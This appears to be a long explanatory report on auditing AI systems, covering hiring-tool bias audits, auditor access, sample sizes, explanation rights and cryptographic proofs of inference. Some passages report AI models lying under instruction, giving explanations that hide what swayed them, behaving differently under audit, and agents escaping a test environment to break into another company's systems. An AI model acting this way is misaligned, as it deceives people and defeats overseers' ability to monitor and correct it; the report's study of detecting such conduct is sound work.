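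The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The delay allows time to finish the standards, but it also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. A hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

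### Internal audits and a prototype for outside assurance

Researchers had proposed more searching examinations before these schemes existed. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, described an internal audit that a company would carry out before releasing a product:

1. Scoping: the auditors compare the intended use with the company's ethical principles and consider whom it could harm.
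2. Mapping: they work out who is involved in the product and interview the people building it.
3. Artifact collection: they gather documents such as descriptions of the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they weigh the results against the principles, write a report and agree on a plan to reduce the risks.

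The paper illustrates the stages with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Unlike a certifier, the internal auditors would routinely test the product, with access that few outsiders get. But they would be company employees, and the company could keep their report private.

Kim and colleagues designed a similar examination for outsiders to carry out. They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for examining outcomes, usually after release. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a matrix that grades each stage of the system's life as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each topic has one grade for the process and another for the outcome. For example, when the topic is whether a tool suits the organisation, the process grade depends on whether the team studied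 how staff do the task today, and the outcome grade depends on whether the tool fits into their work. The assessor then gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessor had too little access to judge.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. From four interviews, the researchers learned that leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. They interviewed seven people there, including three who would use the tool. One of these three wanted to know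 how the model would affect people in need of housing, but had no way to find out.

Six experts who heard a ten-minute presentation of the method generally considered it sound and usable. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for it.

These results suggest that interviews are a promising way to find organisational problems. They provide little evidence about decisions, because the researchers did not collect data on outcomes, such as the model's recorded performance, in either pilot. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call their evidence exploratory. They had set out to assess process and outcomes equally, but outcomes proved harder to assess.

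### Power's argument about auditing controls

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered an explanation for this kind of drift in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British finance, public services and environmental management. Auditors cannot afford to examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine its own system of control and, if that seems to work, rely on it. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations respond by building controls that an auditor can inspect, with policies, responsible officers and signed records. The public still takes a clean report as reassurance about the work itself, although the auditor has examined the controls instead.

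Power described two ways this can go wrong. In "decoupling", a compliance department keeps the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work because staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record. When a scandal follows a clean audit, people usually demand more auditing, so the method stays in use despite its failures.

A certified vendor could follow its procedure and still sell a hiring model that discriminates. Suppose the procedure requires each version to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on a sample of 400 past applications, all from recent graduates, before it goes on sale. The latest version picks 40 of the 200 men and 38 of the 200 women, a ratio of 0.95. An employer then uses it to recruit experienced engineers. The model marks down gaps in employment, which few recent graduates have. It picks 250 of 1,000 men and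 150 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.6.

The certifier's auditor checks five of the year's 20 releases and finds a signed bias test for each. The procedure exists and the vendor follows it, so the vendor keeps its certificate. The certificate is correct and nobody has lied, but the auditor's evidence did not include the engineers' applications.

A better auditor would ask why the sample contains only graduates and whether the vendor monitors results at its customers. ISO/IEC 42001 supports both questions because it covers impact assessment and monitoring. The vendor might then add engineers to the sample, which would expose the fault. Or it might introduce an annual meeting to review whether the sample is suitable, and the next year's auditor would find the minutes in order. Power's argument implies that vendors will choose the meeting wherever keeping minutes costs less than running a new test.

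The AI Act would help somewhat, because the vendor's technical file would have to include the test results and the tool's accuracy for the groups it is meant for. A reader who knew the tool was sold for recruiting engineers could see that a test sample of graduates was inadequate. But the Act requires nobody except the vendor to read the file before the sale. Even if the vendor also holds a certificate, the outsider who examined its procedures has not judged the test results.

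### Whether good controls lead to good outcomes

Defenders of process assurance reply that nobody can measure a system's outcomes before people use it. An impact ratio for engineers can be calculated only after engineers have applied and the tool has rejected some of them. A test also covers only the version tested, while a sound release procedure covers later versions too. Faults are also cheaper to fix early. Kim and colleagues argue that an outside assessment at the planning stage would have made the document-tagging project a less costly failure.

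This is a good reason to audit procedures, but a weaker reason to audit only procedures. The vendor could have run its model on the employer's past applications for engineering jobs before the first new applicant arrived. Once a tool is in use, an auditor can measure its outcomes. The reply is most convincing for rare or unprecedented harms, where there may be no past cases to test.

Older certificates offer some evidence on whether certified organisations do better. The worst case is Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold breast implants across the EU. The certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had approved its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone and hiding this during the certifier's announced visits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to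 make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU has since made surprise audits of device makers compulsory.

Studies of many companies give a better picture of how certified companies usually behave than a single fraud does. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and their sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced the time a facility spent in breach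 of government regulations.

Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates. Both studies tried to account for this, but neither could assign certificates at random. Together, they suggest that a management certificate can be associated with modestly better results, especially on matters close to what the standard covers, but they don't show how a particular product performs.

They also relied on outcomes that others already recorded, such as injuries and breaches of environmental rules. Discrimination by a hiring tool leaves no such record unless someone collects applicants' details and compares how each group fared. ISO/IEC 42001 is also so new that the first certificates are only now reaching the end of their three-year term. Kim and colleagues say that a true test of their own framework would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time, and the same design would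 suit certificates. A cheaper start would be to compare the bias audits that New York employers publish for tools from certified and uncertified vendors, but so much of the data is missing or pooled that only a large difference would show.

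## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

A certifier can check a vendor's procedures by reading files and interviewing staff, but an auditor who wants to know how a hiring tool treats applicants has to see enough of its decisions to rule out chance. To get them, the auditor has to run the tool or obtain records of its use, and the company usually controls both.

### Levels of access

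Auditors take their terms for access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, for example by uploading CVs to a hiring tool and reading the scores. Grey-box access adds some of the values inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible answer. White-box access covers the whole model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes for a particular input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). With white-box access, the auditor can also train the model further to look for abilities it does not normally show.

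In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use this scale and add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, internal test results, details of how the company uses the system, and technical help from its staff. An auditor with full white-box access to a CV scorer may still not know that the employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. A manager could reveal that cut-off to an auditor who has never run the model.

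Logs also fall outside the scale. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes "reviewability", which combines thorough documentation with access to a system's logs. Logs can show how a tool processed real applicants' data, whereas a black-box test shows how it processes the auditor's inputs.

Auditors also need time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the length of the evaluation. They found that outside evaluators of the most capable models typically get days instead of weeks.

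In 2026, outside researchers investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), this was the only outside investigation, and it consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" would poorly describe what these investigators could do.

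### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test some systems without asking the company. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) surveys the methods. Researchers can create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what the system shows them. If two profiles match in everything except age, a consistent difference in results suggests that age is the cause. The Slovak researchers who compared minors and adults on TikTok used such pairs.

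Researchers can also pose as customers. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a team bought job advertisements on Facebook to test whether the platform distributed them in a biased way. The team advertised only real vacancies and collected no personal information about the people who clicked. Other researchers pay volunteers to carry out scripted tasks with their own accounts, because a new account with no history may get unusual results. Others use software to copy public web pages, which is called scraping.

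These tests can be hard to repeat. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings from automated accounts reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly. TikTok may have changed its recommender, or the earlier studies may have had faults. In some, for example, the automated accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of irrelevant ones. Without a record of when TikTok changed its system, an outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

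In the United States, researchers used to worry mainly about the federal computer-crime law, the platforms' terms of service, and a copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections. The computer-crime law is now less of a risk. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much people reveal about themselves on social media, cites rulings such as *Meta v. Bright Data* that scraping public pages while logged out does not breach a platform's terms, because the scraper never accepted them. That reasoning doesn't protect audits that use paired accounts, because the auditor usually has to log in.

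Xiao and colleagues think researchers have overlooked the risk of being accused of fraud. To prove federal wire fraud, a prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded. Sock puppets are deceptive by design. Researchers cannot defend themselves simply by saying they made no money, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. They may have a stronger defense in *Desnick v. ABC*, in which an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters whose only scheme was to expose bad practices. But courts have treated undercover reporters inconsistently, and it is uncertain how they would treat academics.

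The uncertainty itself discourages research, since a university may press its staff to drop a study rather than risk becoming the test case. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem while planning a test of age-verification systems in which participants would have worn simple disguises and shown various identity cards.

European law gives some researchers more protection. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* interprets the Digital Services Act's rule on public data, Article 40(12), as allowing researchers to study systemic risks with fake accounts, even if the platform's terms forbid them. To qualify under that rule, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and take only what they need for that research (European Commission, 2025). Researchers who want a platform's internal data must also belong to a research institution.

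The route to internal data is still new. The European Commission reports that national authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out its plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). None of these rights covers an employer's own hiring tool or a city's benefits software, and outsiders often cannot create test accounts on those systems.

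### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. In a small sample, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, or chance could hide it. Before collecting data, the auditor therefore chooses two error rates. At 95% confidence, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

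*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 95% confidence and 80% power. With rates of 50% and 40%, the sum in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* is about 385.

Small groups make this much harder. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, an auditor needs records of about 19,250 people to find 385 from that group. This figure is cautious because the comparison group would then have nearly 19,000 members, far more than the formula requires. If the auditor uses all of them and divides each group's term in the brackets by that group's own size, about 200 people from the small group are enough, or roughly 10,000 applicants in total. An employer with 2,000 applicants a year would still need five years to collect that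 many records, and might well have changed the tool by then. Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded do not count towards the total.

An auditor also needs more people when selection rates are low. If a tool selects 5% of one group and 4% of the other, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,750 people per group. The gap between the rates is a tenth as large, so its square is a hundredth as large, while the figure in brackets falls only from 0.49 to about 0.086.

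These calculations are for detecting any difference at all. Showing that a ratio is below a threshold takes more data. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, about 167 people per group are enough to detect a difference, but it takes about 1,200 per group to establish that the ratio is below 0.8. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at 95% confidence has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tool treats every group alike.

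An auditor with black-box access but too few real applicants to study can write test CVs. If a tool always gives the same CV the same score, and two CVs that differ only in the name get different scores, then the name affected the score. But the tool may also disadvantage women by deducting points for career gaps, which a test that changes only the name would miss. To measure that effect, the auditor needs test CVs that resemble those of real men and women, and writing them still requires good data about applicants.

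### Who has to prove what

New York's hiring law calls for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, show why this phrase is unclear. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Only a rejection counts as statistically significant, so an auditor who assumes at the start that a tool complies can never get a statistically significant finding of compliance, however much data the employer provides.

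The starting assumption determines who bears the burden of proof, as a legal presumption does. Suppose the law required women's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times men's. The tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has an observed ratio of 0.9, so an auditor who presumes compliance has no reason to fail it. But with so few applicants, a true ratio below 0.8 is also plausible, so an auditor who presumes non-compliance cannot pass it. If the tool had selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the evidence would be strong enough to pass it under either presumption.

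Cen and Alur point out that whether the law presumes compliance affects what companies choose to disclose. If it does, an employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the employer has to supply enough data to show that it complies. This second rule would give auditors better evidence, but small employers could fail because they have few applicants. It is up to lawmakers to choose between the rules, and New York's law does not specify which applies.

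### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and see the outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. If a fault affects one CV in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 CVs will miss it about 90% of the time. Black-box access also prevents an auditor from examining the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may give safe answers only because a filter blocks the unsafe ones, and the auditor cannot tell what would happen if the company changed the filter.

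Test results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can fix the answers it covers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the system for an explanation doesn't solve this, because the explanations language models generate often don't match how they reached their decisions.

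White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is much more efficient than guessing. It can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare answers for signs of this. If a white-box auditor found that nobody could work out the user's politics from the model's internal values, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. An auditor could check a CV scorer for traces of an applicant's sex in the same way, although finding them would not prove that the model used them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and still developing.

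Documents and data can reveal things that no amount of querying would. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and compare it with crash-testing a car. An auditor can find signs of problems in the training data, the training procedure and the model's design, but none of these determines how the finished system behaves, because developers can start from the same data and end up with models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emotional reaction to a post five times the weight of a "like". An auditor who saw the formula could have asked the company to justify it, but would have needed the system's output to find out how it affected people's feeds.

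Despite their titles, the two papers are largely compatible, since Cen and Alur agree that black-box tests are sometimes insufficient. Such tests don't reveal a developer's intentions, and a test of group averages can miss a mistake in one person's case. The papers differ more over how often an auditor needs further access. Cen and Alur doubt that New York's impact ratios require more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. That seems right, because the ratios are averages of outputs. Casper and colleagues draw much of their evidence from deliberate attacks on image and language models, where the auditor is looking for the worst thing a system can do, so an average is little help.

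Black-box results are certain to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor queries the system in use and the company treats the auditor's queries like anyone else's. Cen and Alur are therefore too confident when they write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior. A company can behave differently under audit, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the problems that remain.

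### The risk of leaks

Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. This concern is reasonable, as Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities available with grey-box access can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. But auditors do not always need a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their analyses on the company's servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites, and sign confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors.

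These arrangements take staff time, and Casper and colleagues say designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is still an open problem. Cryptographic proofs may eventually allow some checks without revealing the model.

### An experiment with all three resources

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much access each network had to the inside of the audited model, how many queries or examples the network had, and the network's size, which stood for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

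In the first task, the network estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs, to have a wide range of gaps. They trained the auditing network on 1,155 of these, giving it the correct gap for each, then tested it on 253 others with 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

The second task was to detect substituted answers. The researchers built another 1,500 small classifiers and used the network to predict whether a reported answer came from the auditor's query or a different input.

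In the third task, the network had to recognise lies in the replies of four language models with public weights. The models came from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 24 to 72 billion parameters. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each example, a user asked whether a simple statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly.

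For substituted answers and lies, the researchers scored the network by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points if the network is large enough | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
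| Detect substituted answers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Score improves up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest networks |
| Detect lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

Data and computing power mattered most for measuring fairness gaps. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs more of them.

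For substituted answers, an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the auditor's network. A false "yes" looks exactly like a true one, so the auditor would have to know the model already to spot it. Seeing the model's internal values helped because they carry traces of the input that produced them. The average score was then about 0.69, which is still far from reliable, but this average includes runs with only one query per model, in which extra access hardly helped.

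In detecting lies, access to one internal layer made up for having far fewer examples. The network scored 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 examples and no internal layers. With both 3,000 examples and one layer, it scored 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the network scored 0.78 for Mistral but 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule that gives auditors enough access to one model may give them too little access to another.

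The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who relied on the first figure would badly overestimate them. In one of the new settings, a model picked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. The detectors scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in that setting, no better than guessing. More training examples often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned features of one kind of lie, such as the effect of being told to deceive.

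### What the experiment leaves unsettled

The fairness result is probably the most useful for audits of hiring tools, but its classifiers were much simpler than a commercial product. The researchers also drew half of each set of queries from each group, so they did not test the auditor on a group that makes up only 2% of applicants. The auditor had also learned from more than a thousand similar models whose gaps were known, which no real auditor could expect. It used at most 50 queries per group, far fewer than the 385 needed to distinguish 50% from 40% reliably. Its low average error therefore does not mean that 100 queries could support a legal finding.

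In the substitution task, the internal values came from the same false input as the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an auditor would do against a company that falsified those values separately. The lie-detection task used real language models, but the researchers could inspect them freely because their weights are public. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds for the larger models that companies keep private, or for dishonest answers not prompted by an instruction or a test scenario.

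Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, and that a company unwilling to open its model might offer more data instead. For New York's bias audits, this would mean asking for complete applicant records before source code. Offering more data instead of access would not work for substituted answers, because extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only predictions. The experiment did not measure the value of documents or logs, which the researchers suggest adding to the comparison.

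## Checking a single decision: records, explanations and cryptographic proofs

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. It tells her that a model scored her application and that an independent auditor tested this model and found it accurate and fair. She asks whether the audited model made the decision.

An audit of averages cannot tell an applicant whether the bank used the audited model on her application. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications, of which the audited model would approve 6,000. If the bank uses a different model to refuse 50 applicants, 30 of whom the audited model would have approved, the approval rate falls from 60% to 59.7%, a change that could easily be chance. Publishing the model's rules would not settle the question either, because people who know a rule can still wonder whether anyone applied it to them, as *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues,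 2017) points out.

The applicant could look for an answer in the bank's records, in an explanation of the decision, or in a cryptographic proof.

### Records that allow a replay

To replay a decision, someone runs the same software on the same input and checks that the output is the same. For a loan, the bank would need to keep:

- the applicant's data exactly as the model received them, including anything from a credit bureau
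- the version of the model and of the code that prepares the data
- the cut-off score and any other rule that turns a score into a decision
- any random numbers the software used
- the output, the time and any change that staff made afterwards

A single missing record can make the replay inconclusive. If the bank raised its cut-off from 630 to 650 that month and kept no record of the change, an auditor could reproduce a score of 640 but could not tell whether it should have led to a refusal.

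Random numbers caused this problem in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent residence visas a year. Kroll and colleagues report that its software apparently took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same winners. They propose computing every random number from one recorded starting value (a seed). An official who controlled the seed could try different seeds until a favoured applicant won, so the seed should include numbers from outside sources, such as a public draw or the applicants.

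From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to record events automatically while they run. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that led to a match. It does not expressly require credit scoring logs to include the inputs or the cut-off. A provider could therefore keep logs that help engineers find crashes but do not let anyone rerun a refused application to check the result. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after eight months, the logs may already have been deleted unless another law requires the bank to keep them longer.

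Language models are harder to replay. They usually choose each word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, the same question can produce different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order can affect the sum. If it rounded to whole numbers, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would give 100 from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. A tiny difference in a sum can change which word the model chooses, and that changes the rest of the answer.

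When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Exact replay is therefore possible if the provider designs for it. But a bank that rents a model through an online service rarely controls the server, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time someone complains.

### The legal right to an explanation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people significantly affected by a solely automated decision can generally contest it, give their point of view and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

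The EU Court of Justice considered the applicant's question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her as too great a risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But the score showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

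In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that D&B had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, an expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court listed what D&B should disclose: the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to determine whether the decision was really based on it.

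The EU Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency might provide this by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the score the agency disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal, it also had to explain the difference.

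The ruling gives CK a right to a true explanation but does not require enough detail for her to verify it herself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation even if the person cannot. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

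The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, and the right applies where other EU law does not already provide it. This could help a loan applicant when an officer made the final decision after seeing a score. But the officer may not know how the model arrived at the score, and can then explain only how the bank used it.

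### Whether explanations match the computation

An explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong about the model. Banks often explain a score with a separate program, which typically makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them, and reports which changes affected the result most. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this method. The altered copies often look unlike real applicants, so the researchers built models that could detect them. These models discriminated against real people but applied a harmless rule to the copies, and the explanation programs often named the feature used in that rule as the reason for the decision. One of the tests used German credit records.

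Language models can write their own explanations, but these can leave out what influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they preceded the real question with sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed such a bias, and only one mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

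Companies have since replaced these models, and current ones may give misleading explanations at a different rate, but the percentages show that a model's own explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a decision. A better explanation would make a testable claim, along the lines the Court suggested. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of €31,000 instead of €28,000, an expert can change that one number and run the model again, but has to know that it is the model the bank used.

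### Commitments

Kroll and colleagues wanted a way to show that an authority had made its decisions under announced rules and applied those rules consistently, a property they call procedural regularity. They start with the cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope.

A bank can commit to a model by combining the model's file with a secret random number and putting both through a standard function that produces a short string. It publishes the string on a known date and keeps the file and the number private. If it later reveals both, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. In practice nobody can find a different file that gives the same string, so the bank cannot swap models unnoticed. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a likely model and testing the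 guess against the string.

The bank could still commit to a meaningless file or destroy what it needs to open the commitment. A court could hold this against the bank, but it would not learn what the model was. Opening the commitment also reveals the model, which the bank may accept in a closed hearing but not for every refused applicant.

### Zero-knowledge proofs, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank show that a statement about the hidden file is true without revealing anything else about the file. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues describe, the decision-maker commits to its policy, the input in a particular case and the outcome. It then proves that applying the committed policy to the committed input gives the committed outcome.

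Many modern proof systems work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers rewrite the model's calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers.
2. The bank runs the model on the applicant's data and commits to every value in the calculation.
3. The software combines the equations into polynomials that match only if every equation holds.
4. The bank shows that they match at a random point that it could not predict.
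5. Extra random numbers mask the values in this check, so that it does not reveal the model.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) rewrites division as a multiplication and a remainder, because the proof system cannot divide directly. If the model needs a monthly income from a yearly income of €31,000, the bank supplies 2,583 and a remainder of 4. The system checks that 2,583 × 12 + 4 = 31,000 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 11. A false answer of 2,584 would need a remainder of −8, which the check rejects.

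One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are 10¹⁸ possible points, a false calculation has at most one chance in a trillion of passing.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how audits can use these tools. The company commits to a model, and the auditor tests it through proofs and certifies the commitment. Each customer then receives a decision and a proof that the committed model produced it. A loan applicant's software could check the proof without seeing the model.

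### What proofs cost

Checking a proof is quick, but making one can take far longer than running the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, measured both for a single output from several kinds of model:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
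| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Very small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

These figures are encouraging for the loan applicant because many credit scores come from regressions not much larger than the one in the table. At 0.1 seconds each, proving the results of a test on 10,000 past applications would take about 17 minutes. The same number of proofs for the language model would take 322 days on one machine, and each would cover only a single token (a word or part of a word).

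A bank can also give its decision immediately and the proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". It could reduce the work further by making proofs only when someone challenges a decision. If the bank used the wrong model in 1% of cases, challenging 300 decisions at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. An applicant would still have no proof about their own decision unless someone challenged it.

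The time needed to prove a run of a larger model has fallen quickly. *zkLLM*, a proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds for one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model. That is 40 to 64 times less than *zkLLM*, though part of the gain comes from a faster graphics chip. At that rate, a loan file of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds. *Sable* also specifies every rounding step, which deals with the replay problem, but it does not yet hide the model. FlashProve, another recent system, hides the model and takes a similar time per active parameter.

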